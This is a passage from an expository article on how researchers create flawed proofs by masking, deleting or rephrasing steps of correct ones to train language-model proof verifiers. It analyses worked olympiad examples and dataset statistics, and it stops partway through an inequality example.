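# Making incorrect proofs from correct ones to train proof verifiers, and what makes a flawed proof hard to detect

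## Why proof verifiers need incorrect proofs

A proof verifier is a language model that reads a mathematical problem and a proposed proof, both in ordinary mathematical prose, and judges whether the proof is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs mechanically, but only if they are written in its own formal language. A verifier doesn't need a formal proof, but it can be wrong, as a human referee can.

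Verifiers give their verdicts in several forms. The verifier in *Proof-RM*, from Peking University (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), answers true or false. The one trained for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first lists the problems it finds, then gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Others use the scale of 0 to 7 points used in mathematical olympiads. Some verifiers also receive a marking scheme and a reference proof, meaning an official or otherwise trusted solution, but neither is available for a new theorem. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with and without these aids.

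### What verifiers are for

The most obvious use of a proof verifier is grading proofs, and the number of proofs to grade has grown quickly. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and about half of them were unverified at release, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Within days, three had been withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen more had been revised. Liu also describes a checking system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another validates them. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that OpenAI's internal model had missed.

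A second use is best-of-k selection, in which a model writes k proofs of the same statement and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. Researchers measure how well this works by averaging the true grade of the chosen proof over many sets of k candidates. The benefit depends heavily on the verifier. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), which used 16 candidates per problem, the proofs chosen by the best evaluator averaged 4.14 points out of 7, while those chosen by a simple correct-or-incorrect judge averaged 2.48. Proofs chosen by human experts from the same candidates would have averaged 4.62.

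The third use of a verifier is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Shao and colleagues trained their proof writer this way. Speed matters as well as accuracy, since the verifier has to score a very large number of attempts. *QED-Nano* (2026), a recipe for teaching a small model to prove hard theorems, uses the small open model GPT-OSS-20B as its judge during training because it responds faster.

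A verifier can err by accepting a flawed proof (false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (false rejection), and current models differ widely in the balance between the two. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a range of models judge 888 model-written proofs of university-level statements and compared the verdicts with those of experts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but also 62.1% of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted only about 27% of the flawed proofs but rejected 21% of the valid ones. Error rates would be lower in everyday use, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic checker gave inconsistent verdicts, but those are the proofs for which one would want a verifier.

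Accepting an incorrect proof is especially damaging when the verifier's verdict serves as a reward, because training then makes the model write more proofs with the same flaw, and the next round starts from that model. In best-of-k selection, a larger k yields more good proofs but also makes it more likely that the verifier will rate a bad one too highly.

### A right answer on an invalid proof

Much of language models' recent progress in mathematics came from problems with a short final answer, which a program can compare with the known answer, so no verifier is needed. Yang and colleagues print a generated solution that shows the limits of this comparison.

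A repunit is a whole number whose digits are all ones: 1, 11, 111 and so on. The problem asks for all polynomials f with real coefficients such that f(n) is a repunit whenever n is. The model answers

f(x) = (10^j (9x + 1)^d − 1) / 9, for integers d ≥ 0 and j ≥ 1 − d,

which is right. It is also easy to check that these polynomials work. The repunit with k ones equals (10^k − 1)/9, so if n is that repunit then 9n + 1 = 10^k, and the formula gives (10^(j+dk) − 1)/9, the repunit with j + dk ones.

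That is half of the problem. The other half is to show that no other polynomial works. The generated solution's only argument for this is that the condition has to hold for all repunits, "which are infinite and distinct." This restates the condition and proves nothing. A proof takes only a few lines. Set y = 9x + 1 and g(y) = 9f(x) + 1, so that g turns powers of ten into powers of ten. If g has degree d, the ratio g(10^k)/10^(dk) approaches the leading coefficient of g as k grows. But each ratio is a power of ten, and powers of ten can approach a nonzero limit only if they eventually all equal the same value, say 10^j. So g(y) equals 10^j y^d at infinitely many points, and two polynomials that agree at infinitely many points are the same.

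A program that compares final answers would give the generated solution full marks. The conclusion the solution jumps to is also true. The error is a gap, meaning a missing or unjustified step, not a false statement. Gaps are hard to judge because every written proof leaves something out, and someone has to decide how much a proof may omit.

How often correct answers come with flawed proofs varies by model. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), human judges read solutions to recent answer-based competition problems and found a correct proof behind only 59.5% of the answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar rate of correct final answers, but its score dropped by only about 8% when the judges also required a valid proof. Measuring answer accuracy alone would have missed this difference between the models.

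Many problems have no final answer to check. Four of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad ask only for a proof, and the other two ask for an answer and a proof. Researchers have tried to convert such problems into ones with a checkable answer, for instance by replacing "prove this inequality" with "which way does the inequality go?" To test how much proving the converted problems still require, Yang and colleagues asked an undergraduate with modest competition experience to guess the answers without constructing a full proof. On one set of converted inequalities, the student was right 84% of the time with a limit of one minute per problem, mostly by plugging in special values. On a set of theorems recast as "prove or disprove", the student was right 70% of the time with a limit of five minutes. Rewarding a model for correct answers to such problems therefore teaches it to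 guess.

### Why wrong proofs are scarce

A verifier has to learn to judge the proof itself, so it needs both proofs labelled correct (positive examples) and proofs labelled incorrect (negative examples). Positive examples are plentiful because competitions and textbooks publish correct solutions, and large collections of them exist. There is no comparable published source of incorrect solutions. For their training data, Yang and colleagues gathered 3,688 solutions from olympiads, the Putnam competition and Chinese entrance examinations, none of which could serve as a negative example. The only incorrect human-written proofs in their collection came from students in an olympiad class, who supplied 22 incorrect scripts and 55 correct ones.

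Language models, on the other hand, can write any number of wrong proofs, but these don't come with trustworthy labels. Yang and colleagues had four undergraduates label 864 proofs by hand. Two of them read each proof and a third settled disagreements, and the work took about 90 hours in total. At that rate, labelling a training set of 20,000 proofs would take more than 2,000 hours. Shao and colleagues, who had experts score their first batch of proofs, report that labelling by hand takes longer as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. Mathematicians also found checking difficult in First Proof, a test in which they gave AI systems lemmas from their own current research. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, a member of the First Proof team, says that the first round taught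 them "how difficult it can be to check the correctness of the results".

Correct proofs can also be in short supply. Kong and colleagues picked difficult model-written proofs for experts to label, and so many were wrong that a verifier trained on them would have tended to reject everything. They had to add about 1,200 correct proofs, made by repairing the wrong ones, to roughly 2,000 expert labels. This is consistent with the general complaint that incorrect proofs are scarce, since Kong and colleagues had already paid for the experts, and it suggests that expert reading time is the scarce resource.

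### The Open Proof Corpus

The most direct remedy is to have people grade proofs, and the Open Proof Corpus is the best-known attempt. It holds 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, nearly all from school and university competitions. Six language models from 2025 wrote the proofs, and human judges found 43% of them correct, which leaves close to 2,900 incorrect proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Judges saw the problem, an official solution where one existed, and the proof without the name of the model that wrote it. They marked the proof correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification, and could highlight the faulty sentences. They could also abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. After several hundred proofs, the team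 began giving judges a summary of each proof written by o4-mini, one of the six models, with a list of possible problems but no verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. The summaries might also have biased judges towards the model's opinions, so the team compared how often o4-mini and the judges agreed before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

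The written instructions specified which gaps a correct proof could contain. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a full grading, so it could contain a small calculation error, miss an easily settled edge case, or skip a step that follows easily. It counted as incorrect if it called a step trivial when it wasn't obviously trivial, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that a quick search would not find. Another team could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere. For example, when Yang and colleagues reuse the proofs that Ma and colleagues had graded from 0 to 7, they count only a 7 as correct. A proof that scored 6 is therefore a negative example in their dataset, though it would be a positive one under the 5-point threshold.

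Two judges independently read about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)^2 + p^2, and p is about 5%. This estimate is probably low, because a well-hidden flaw is likely to escape both judges, which violates the assumption of independence. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not have fixed.

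Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of the labeled proofs to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its accuracy at judging proofs of unseen problems rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. But that training set is small, and its proofs contain the mistakes of 2025 models. Making a new set for newer models or harder mathematics would require assembling the judges again.

### Two demands on a negative example

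A useful negative example must really be wrong, and it must be wrong in a way that is not obvious.

The first demand is stricter than it looks, because a proof can contain a mistake and still be correct by any sensible standard. Kong and colleagues had experts separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They note that the first error in a model's proof is often recoverable. If the training data labels proofs with only recoverable errors as incorrect, the verifier learns to reject correct proofs.

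Second, incorrect proofs should teach a verifier to follow the mathematics. Yang and colleagues include 1,489 "naive negatives" in their data, about a fifth of all their negatives. These are degenerate texts, such as very short proofs or refusals to answer. Their labels are not in doubt, but a verifier could reject all of them by length and tone alone, and it would then still accept the fluent, confident but broken proofs that models write. Models rarely admit failure. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from the Open Proof Corpus, the model admitted that it could not solve the problem in only 114.

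The two demands conflict because whoever labels a proof also has to find its flaw. A mistake that is harder for the verifier in training to detect is also harder for the person or model labelling the proof, so some flawed proofs are labelled correct. A labeller who searches hard for hidden flaws risks the opposite error of marking sound proofs as wrong. In one batch that Yang and colleagues checked by hand, language models had marked 13 olympiad proofs as wrong, but the human checkers agreed on only 4 of them.

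Four methods are meant to supply or check incorrect proofs without an expert reading every proof. In mask completion, used by Yang and colleagues, a model fills in key steps that have been hidden in a reference proof. In rephrasing, a model rewrites a whole reference proof in its own style and sometimes makes it incorrect. In the third method, used by Ospanov and colleagues, a person or model is instructed to put errors into a correct proof. Fourth, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the step at which a proof fails.

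## Masking key steps and having a model refill them

The simplest way to make an incorrect proof from a correct one is to delete part of it. A short program can do this, and nobody has to read the result, as long as the proof needed the deleted part.

### Deleting part of a proof

In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) of Princeton University used deletion to train a verifier for NLProofS, a system that derives everyday statements from a list of facts. Each proof step combines a few premises into a conclusion, and the verifier scores the step's validity from 0 to 1. The valid training steps came from existing proofs. To get invalid ones, the team removed some of a valid step's premises or swapped one premise for a distractor, an unneeded fact that a keyword search picked from the same list. They called the results pseudo-negatives and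 labelled them all invalid without checking them by hand.

Some of those labels are doubtful. One proof in their data combines the premise "a bird is a kind of organism" with the rule that if nobody can identify an organism's fossil, the organism is probably extinct. It concludes that the same holds for birds. Removing the premise about birds makes the step formally incomplete, but any reader would supply the missing fact and accept the conclusion. The team also made negatives by copying a premise and presenting it as the conclusion, which they concede is "technically valid but not useful". A verifier trained on these labels learns to reject pointless steps along with wrong ones. That was acceptable for NLProofS, which uses the verifier to choose between candidate steps. When people inspected 100 generated steps from each version of the system, 65% were valid without the verifier-guided search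 and 77% with it.

Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *LeanTutor*, delete steps from mathematical proofs to test a tutoring system for students, not to train a verifier. They skip one randomly chosen step near the end of short proofs about the arithmetic of natural numbers, which gives them 146 incorrect proofs. They describe the step as one of the last three lines, but in longer proofs their algorithm picks from the three lines before the last one, so the last line is always kept and the proof still appears finished.

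One of their examples is a proof by induction that a + b = b + a. In the inductive step, one assumes that a + n = n + a and has to show that a + (n + 1) = (n + 1) + a. Two rewriting steps turn this goal into (a + n) + 1 = (n + a) + 1. The program has deleted the next line, which should apply the assumption, so the proof continues with "since both sides are equal, we are done with the proof". Assuming the equality that has to be shown is a typical student error.

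Deleting a line makes a proof incorrect only if the line was necessary, and sometimes it wasn't. Patel and colleagues could check this because every line of their proofs has a counterpart in Lean. They excluded proofs that still produced no error in Lean after the deletion when testing the tutor. Ordinary proofs can't be checked this way. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that deletion misses many kinds of student error and can create unrealistic ones. Deletion also leaves a visible jump in the text, so a verifier trained on these proofs could learn to look for jumps without following the mathematics.

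### Refilling the hole

Mask completion fills the gap left by a removed step with new text. The method comes from *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which the Peking University team first released in February 2026 as *Proof-RM*. The team splits a problem's reference proof into steps, hides the key ones, and asks a language model to fill them in, given the problem and the masked proof. The completed proof keeps most of the reference author's wording, with one or more passages written by the model.

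The masked proofs in their training set come from two competitions. For the Putnam, they used the official solutions, and for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), they used solutions that the olympiad coach Evan Chen publishes on his website. They left out geometry problems. Two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3.1, refilled the masked steps.

The model tries to fill in the masked steps correctly and may succeed, so this method doesn't determine the proof's label in advance, as deletion is supposed to. Other models have to judge every completed proof, and people check a sample of their verdicts. This takes more work, but the flawed proofs contain errors that a capable model made while trying to be right, which are the kind a verifier will meet when it grades real attempts. The method also produces correct proofs that mix original and refilled passages, so a verifier can't treat every refilled passage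 as a sign of error.

### Which steps to hide

Yang and colleagues describe the hidden passages only as key steps. They don't specify how to split a proof, who or what decides that a step is key, how long a hidden passage can be, or how many passages can be hidden in one proof.

These choices matter a great deal, as one can see from a benchmark that hides steps for a different purpose. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Proof*, want to measure how well models reason within long proofs. They took proofs from recent research papers, hid one formula at a time, and asked models to reconstruct it. The benchmark has 292 such problems. Since a test is useless if the model can guess the answer from nearby text, they wrote explicit rules for the AI agent that selects the formulas:

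- The mask covers a complete formula, not a fragment of one.
- Recovering the formula takes information from the theorem, earlier definitions or lemmas, and the overall argument, not only the neighbouring lines.
- The step is necessary, so that the proof would break without it. Routine algebra does not qualify.
- A model can't recover the formula from a standard template, by symmetry, or by working backwards from later lines.
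- Each proof gets at most three masks, and a short or trivial proof may get none.

To test whether the rules made a difference, Zhang and colleagues also hid formulas at random. DeepSeek-V3.2 reconstructed 74.4% of the randomly chosen formulas but only 29.0% of those chosen by the rules. For Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, the figures were 50.6% and 8.1%. In a separate analysis, they masked every candidate position in 30 proofs and recorded how often models could get the answer by a shortcut. The rate was 90.0% for bookkeeping steps, 77.9% for algebraic manipulation, and 52.9% for steps that apply a lemma or theorem.

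For generating training data, these results suggest that random masks would give mostly correct refills, while masks over the difficult steps would give mostly incorrect ones. The rule for choosing masks therefore largely determines the balance between positive and negative examples, and another team could not reproduce that balance from the phrase "key steps" alone.

The choice of what to mask also affects the kind of error the model makes. In the benchmark, the hidden text is always a formula, so a wrong refill is a false formula. In one problem, the model had to supply two matrices from which one can compute a given polynomial f(x, y). DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking returned matrices of the right form but with two signs flipped, which give f(x, −y) instead. Such errors are fairly easy to label because a judge only has to compare the refill with the original formula. The judge model that Zhang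 and colleagues use agrees with human experts 96.8% of the time. Comparison with the original is not enough when the hidden passage is an argument in words, because a different argument may be just as valid, and a flawed one can contain no false formulas.

### How many refilled proofs are labelled incorrect

Yang and colleagues' training set contains 657 masked proofs labelled correct and 1,653 labelled incorrect. Proofs that models wrote from scratch, seeing only the problem, are split about evenly, with 2,777 labelled correct and 2,665 incorrect. But the two groups cover different problems, since many of the proofs written from scratch, and none of the masked ones, come from OlympiadBench, a large collection of competition problems. It is fairer to compare proofs from the same competition and the same model, which is possible in two cases.

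| Competition and model | Masked: correct | Masked: incorrect | From scratch: correct | From scratch: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, DeepSeek-R1 | 288 | 500 (63%) | 369 | 194 (34%) |
| USAMO, DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 635 (89%) | 46 | 125 (73%) |
| All in the training set | 657 | 1,653 (72%) | 2,777 | 2,665 (49%) |

In both cases, the masked proofs have the higher share of incorrect ones, even though the model was given most of a correct proof. One likely reason is that a model filling in missing steps has to follow someone else's approach through what may be its hardest part, instead of choosing an approach it can finish.

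However, these percentages describe only the proofs left after filtering, so they are not failure rates. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all the model verdicts on it agreed. If the verdicts disagreed more often on correct refills than on flawed ones, the filter would have raised the share of flawed proofs. The team also discarded whole batches when people disagreed with the models' labels too often, which is why the masked proofs include none from OlympiadBench. The 2,310 masked proofs come from a smaller number of reference solutions. The training set has 715 refilled versions of 120 USAMO reference solutions, or about six for each.

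### A trap that never gets built

Yang and colleagues print several flawed proofs and attribute three of them to mask completion. The first of these three is about a game on a row of 2,000 empty squares. Two players, here called Ann and Ben, take turns writing either S or O in an empty square, and Ann starts. The first to complete SOS in three adjacent squares wins. If the row fills up without an SOS, the game is a draw. The task is to prove that Ben can always win.

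The main idea is a trap made of an S, two blanks and another S. The first player to write in one of the blanks loses. If that player writes an O, the opponent completes SOS by writing an S in the other blank. If the player writes an S, the opponent completes SOS with an O.

The end of the proof is also sound. On Ben's turn, the number of empty squares is always odd, so some empty square has neighbours that are both empty or both filled, and Ben can safely write an O there. As long as he has such moves, Ann eventually runs out of other squares and has to write inside a trap. But this only works if the board has a trap, so the proof has to show that Ben can build one.

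In the refilled passage, Ben looks for an S already on the board and tries to write another S three squares away from it. If he can't, he makes the safe move described above. The model then writes that the second player "can eventually create a trap" because the board has 2,000 squares, and gives no further argument.

The strategy is wrong as written, although Yang and colleagues classify the error as an overlooked precondition. Suppose Ann writes an O on every turn. Ben never finds an S to build on, so he always makes his safe move, which is also an O. The row fills with O's and the game is a draw.

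A short repair is to have Ben write an S himself on his first turn, far from both ends of the row and from Ann's letter. Ann's next move can interfere on only one side of that S, so Ben builds the trap on the other side, unless her move already lets him complete SOS. Ben can therefore always build a trap, as the model's proof assumed, but the strategy in that proof doesn't always produce one.

### A polygon reduced to four sides

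The second example starts with a convex polygon in which every side and every diagonal has rational length. Drawing all the diagonals cuts the polygon into smaller pieces. The task is to prove that the sides of these pieces also have rational lengths.

The refilled proof writes the position of point D as a weighted average of points A, B and C, with weights x, y and z that add up to 1, and derives linear equations for the weights from the known distances. This part of the argument is correct. The equations have rational coefficients, and their determinant is 16 times the square of the area of triangle ABC, so it isn't zero. The weights are therefore rational, so the diagonals AC and BD cut each other into pieces of rational length.

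But this settles the problem only for a polygon with four sides. In a larger polygon, many diagonals cross the same diagonal, and a side of a small piece may lie between two crossing points without touching a corner of the polygon. The reference solution deals with this in two sentences. Suppose that such a side AB lies on a diagonal XY, with the points in the order X, A, B, Y. Then

AB = XY − XA − YB.

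The length XY is rational by assumption. XY crosses another diagonal at A, and the endpoints of these two diagonals form a quadrilateral whose sides and diagonals all have rational lengths. XA is therefore rational by the result for quadrilaterals, and so is YB by the same argument. So AB is rational too.

The refilled proof skips all of this and goes straight to the quadrilateral. Yang and colleagues describe the mistake as a misuse of "without loss of generality", the phrase mathematicians use when they treat one case and the others follow from it. Here the other cases do follow, and every formula in the printed part of the calculation is correct. A strong mathematician might fill in the missing reduction without noticing its absence, but someone who reads only what is on the page cannot tell whether the writer knew the reduction or had only solved an easy case.

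### A recurrence instead of a formula

In the third example, a player holds R red, W white and B blue cards and plays them one at a time, taking a penalty for each. The penalty for a blue card is the number of white cards still in hand. For a white card it is twice the number of red cards left, and for a red card it is three times the number of blue cards left. The task is to find the smallest possible total penalty, and the number of ways to achieve it, as a function of R, W and B.

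The proof correctly gives the smallest total penalty as the minimum of BW, 2WR and 3RB, with a brief argument by induction. It counts the ways to achieve this minimum with a recurrence, which computes the answer for one hand from the answers for smaller hands. The player may play a blue card next only if BW equals the minimum, a white card only if 2WR does, and a red card only if 3RB does. The number of ways for a hand is the sum of the numbers for the hands that remain after each permitted play, and an empty hand counts as one way.

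It is easy to test this on one card of each colour. There are six possible orders:

| Order of play | Cost |
|---|---|
| blue, red, white | 1 |
| white, blue, red | 2 |
| blue, white, red | 3 |
| red, white, blue | 3 |
| red, blue, white | 4 |
| white, red, blue | 5 |

So the smallest cost is 1, and there is one way to achieve it. The recurrence gives the same count. The three products start at BW = 1, 2WR = 2 and 3RB = 3, so blue has to go first. With no blue cards left, BW and 3RB are both 0 while 2WR is still 2, so red goes next and white goes last.

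The two agree because playing a given colour next is optimal exactly when its product is the smallest. The recurrence is therefore correct for every hand, if one recomputes the minimum after each card and ignores colours that have run out. The proof is unfinished, not false, because it stops before the explicit formula. When the hand has at least one card of each colour, there is one optimal way to play if a single product is the smallest. If two products tie for smallest, there are W + 1 ways when they are BW and 2WR, R + 1 when they are 2WR and 3RB, and B + 1 when they are 3RB and BW. If all three are equal, there are R + W + B ways.

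The proof counts as incorrect because of a marking convention. Yang and colleagues instructed the judging models that "if closed form exists, a recurrence is not enough". This is a reasonable standard for a competition question that asks for a function of R, W and B, but the same proof would probably earn a good share of the points under a scheme with partial credit. A verifier trained on this label learns how much its makers want an answer to contain, rather than how to find a mathematical error.

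### Why the errors tend to be gaps

In all three examples, the model left out a justification or stopped early, and in two of them it wrote nothing false. Yang and colleagues report the same tendency in their masked proofs generally, and say the typical errors are overlooked preconditions, conditions taken for granted, and parts of the question left unanswered. They call this a rule of thumb and do not count error types. It has exceptions. One of their examples of an overlooked precondition comes from a proof written from scratch, in which the model takes a limit without showing that the function is continuous.

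There are good reasons to expect the tendency. A model that writes a whole proof has to find its own lemmas, and it may invent one. In another of the printed examples, a model working from scratch cites a "known inequality", according to which all positive numbers a, b, c and d with product 1 satisfy

a/b + b/c + c/d + d/a ≥ a + b + c + d.

This is false. For a = 27, b = 3, c = 1/3 and d = 1/27, the left side is about 27.0 and the right side about 30.4. In a masked proof, the reference supplies the notation, most of the lemmas and the overall plan, all of them correct, so the model has less to invent and fewer chances to state something false. It still has to explain why a step works.

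The model also has the text after the mask to work from. In the game of S's and O's, the rest of the proof depends on a trap being on the board, and the model simply fills in that there will be one. It is unclear how much this matters in general. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of the text after the mask in a sample of their problems, the accuracy of two small models fell only slightly, from 23.8% to 23.1% for one and from 24.4% to 20.8% for the other. This suggests that models do not rely heavily on later text when they reconstruct a formula. Later text may help more with writing a plausible connecting paragraph, which is a looser task.

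The kind of step hidden may also matter. On the benchmark, three strong models averaged 58.1% accuracy for direct proofs but only 24.3% for proofs by case analysis or by reduction to a simpler problem. The polygon problem needs such a reduction. A model that leaves out the reduction can still solve the simpler problem correctly, so the omission is the only error.

The expert's text around the hole makes these gaps easier to miss. A reader who has checked the trap and the safe moves in the game and found no errors has some reason to trust the sentence in between. An expert's way of writing can also make an omission look deliberate. In the card problem, the recurrence follows a remark that the calculation is "annoying", "so we just state the result". The remark sounds like the expert's, and readers often accept an unproved result from a writer who evidently could prove it, but the model wrote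 this result.

However, refilling can leave traces of its own. The proof about the game ends with "Together these two claims finish the problem", but only one claim remains. The model evidently replaced the other with its description of the strategy. A verifier could learn to look for such mismatches, or for a change of style partway through, and do well on masked proofs without getting better at mathematics.

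Correct refills should discourage this, because they contain the same changes of style. There are plenty of them for the Putnam problems, where the training set has 1,066 correct and 1,018 incorrect proofs written wholly or partly in the words of the reference, counting the untouched official solutions. For the USAMO it has only 200 correct proofs like these, against 635 incorrect ones, so a verifier that rejected every USAMO proof in Chen's style would be right about three-quarters of the time.

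## Rephrasing a correct proof and the errors that slip in

In rephrasing, Yang and colleagues give a model the problem and a complete correct proof, and ask it to rewrite the proof in its own style. Unlike mask completion, which is part of the same pipeline, rephrasing doesn't require the model to supply missing mathematics, so most of the results are correct. But the model writes every sentence anew and can introduce an error in any of them.

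### How many rephrased proofs are wrong

The training set contains 6,394 rephrased proofs labelled correct and 825 labelled incorrect, so about one in nine is labelled incorrect. This share varies widely by problem source.

| Problems | Rewriting model | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench, open-ended questions | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,475 | 59 | 4% |
| OlympiadBench, other problems | GPT-5-mini | 1,252 | 75 | 6% |
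| OlympiadBench, other problems | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,175 | 130 | 10% |
| Putnam | GPT-5-mini | 841 | 115 | 12% |
| Putnam | DeepSeek-R1 | 742 | 170 | 19% |
| Putnam | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 779 | 198 | 20% |
| USAMO | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 78 | 38% |

DeepSeek-R1 rewrote proofs from every source, and the share of incorrect rewrites rose from 4% to 38% across the sources. The obvious explanation is that harder proofs are harder to rephrase. *RePro* (2026) reports a similar trend for two older methods that rewrite competition problems rather than proofs. About 90% of the rewritten problems had a correct reference answer at the easiest levels, but only 75–80% at the hardest.

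Harder proofs are also harder to judge, however, so part of the rise may come from correct rephrasings that the judging models rejected. The olympiad proofs mentioned earlier were GPT-5-mini's rephrasings of USAMO solutions, and human checkers found that the models had wrongly rejected most of them. Yang and colleagues discarded that batch, but the 78 USAMO negatives in the table come from the same kind of task.

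### Can models rewrite mathematics without changing it?

Few studies directly measure how often models break a correct proof by paraphrasing it. The closest, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), is encouraging. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite other models' USAMO 2026 proofs in a standard format before grading, with instructions to preserve the mathematics. The researchers checked by hand and found that Gemini followed the instructions reliably, though they give no error rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the models in the table above, and it had less freedom because it was tidying the proofs rather than retelling them in its own style.

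Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use a more thorough rewrite in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A model reorganises a proof into self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, then checks the blocks one at a time. Because the rewritten proof may not match the original, they added an optional loop in which the model compares the two versions and fixes the differences. Their checker located errors less well without this comparison.

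*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines a sample of 50 reasoning steps that a model had translated into logic and that had passed a check by Z3, an automatic solver. It classifies 46 translations as faithful, three as stronger than the original claim, one as changed in meaning, and none as weaker. For *TaoBench* (2026), a model rewrote 150 formal items using only the standard definitions of Mathlib, Lean's main library. It failed at least once on 30 of them. Across all its failed attempts, it failed more often to match the original's meaning (154 times) than to compile (79 times).

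Evidence from outside mathematics suggests the errors are few but can be serious. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make a complicated edit to a work document and then reverse it, for example by splitting a ledger into several files and merging them again. On a scale where 100 means perfect recovery, GPT-5-mini averaged 86.3 after one round trip and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 96.8. They call the errors "sparse but severe". These scores aren't error rates for rephrasing, which is a simpler task. But if newer models copy more faithfully, as the gap between these two may indicate, rephrasing will yield fewer accidental errors for training.

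People can also disagree about whether a rewrite has changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators compared academic text before and after a model polished it. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

### Why rare errors are useful and expensive

The incorrect rephrasings are long, fluent and almost entirely correct, with mistakes that Yang and colleagues describe as "hidden inside large chunks of correct reasoning". A verifier can't use tone or layout to find these mistakes, because the training set has nearly eight correct proofs of the same kind for each incorrect one.

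The rephrased proofs that stay correct are useful too, because they make up almost two-thirds of all the model-written proofs labelled correct. Without rephrasing, fewer than half of the remaining model-written proofs would be correct, and a verifier could be right about most of them by rejecting anything that sounded like a language model. But a verifier could still learn to recognise a model's retellings of published solutions and always accept them, and it would be right about 89% of them.

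Rephrasing requires generating and judging many proofs for each negative. It took 7,219 rephrased proofs to obtain 825 negatives, or almost nine proofs per negative, compared with 1.4 for masking. Models judge every proof five times, so rephrasing takes about 44 verdicts per negative and masking takes 7, not counting the proofs that the filter removed.

When errors are rare, the negative labels are also less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 rephrased proofs are flawed, and that the judges reject 60% of flawed proofs and 2% of correct ones. They reject 30 flawed proofs and 19 correct ones, so almost two-fifths of the negatives are correct proofs. If 700 were flawed, as might happen with masking, the same judges would reject 420 flawed proofs and only 6 correct ones. A spot check of a few dozen rephrased proofs will contain too few negatives to reveal the problem.

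### Augmenting: new wording, same mathematics

The method that Yang and colleagues call "augment" looks similar but has a different purpose. The model slightly rewords the proof or translates it into another language, and it is supposed to leave the reasoning unchanged, with any mistakes in the same place.

Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand their small collection of student scripts. The model produced 165 reworded versions labelled correct and 122 labelled incorrect, and the same numbers of translations. That is three rewordings per correct script and between five and six per incorrect one, which brings the two labels closer to balance. They count these texts as human-sourced data, which suggests that each version kept the label two olympiad coaches had given the original. For rephrased proofs, by contrast, models judge the new text.

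Keeping the old label is safe only if the model leaves mistakes in place. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step, gives reason to doubt this. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had left out a transpose and so multiplied two matrices whose dimensions didn't match. The Lean version could not compile with this mistake, so the system corrected it, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

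When a model rewords a proof in prose, no compiler pushes it towards repairs, so the repair rate for augmented proofs may be much lower. But the asymmetry would do harm even at a low rate, because each silent repair adds a correct proof labelled incorrect to the training data.

### An inequality called strict

Yang and colleagues print the end of one incorrect rephrased proof. The problem takes six positive numbers a < b < c < d < e < f, sets S = a + c + e and T = b + d + f, and asks for a proof that

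2ST > √( 3(S + T) · (S(bd + bf + df) + T(ac + ae + ce)) ).

After some 1,500 words, which Yang and colleagues replace with a short note, the model has reduced the problem to two expressions, here called A and B:

A = 3b(a + 4b + f)

B = (a + 2b)(b + 2f) + (2b + f)(2a + b)

It then uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, or AM-GM. This states that (A + B)/2 is at least √(AB) for positive A and B, with equality exactly when A = B. The original problem has a strict inequality, so the model tries to rule out equality. It correctly works out that A = B would require

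8b² − 2ab − 2bf − 4af = 0,

and remarks that this does not hold in general. As a test it takes a = 1, b = 2 and f = 3, which gives A = 72 and B = 68. From this it concludes that the inequality is always strict.

The conclusion is false, and the model already had the equation that shows it. Solving for f gives

f = b(4b − a) / (2a + b).

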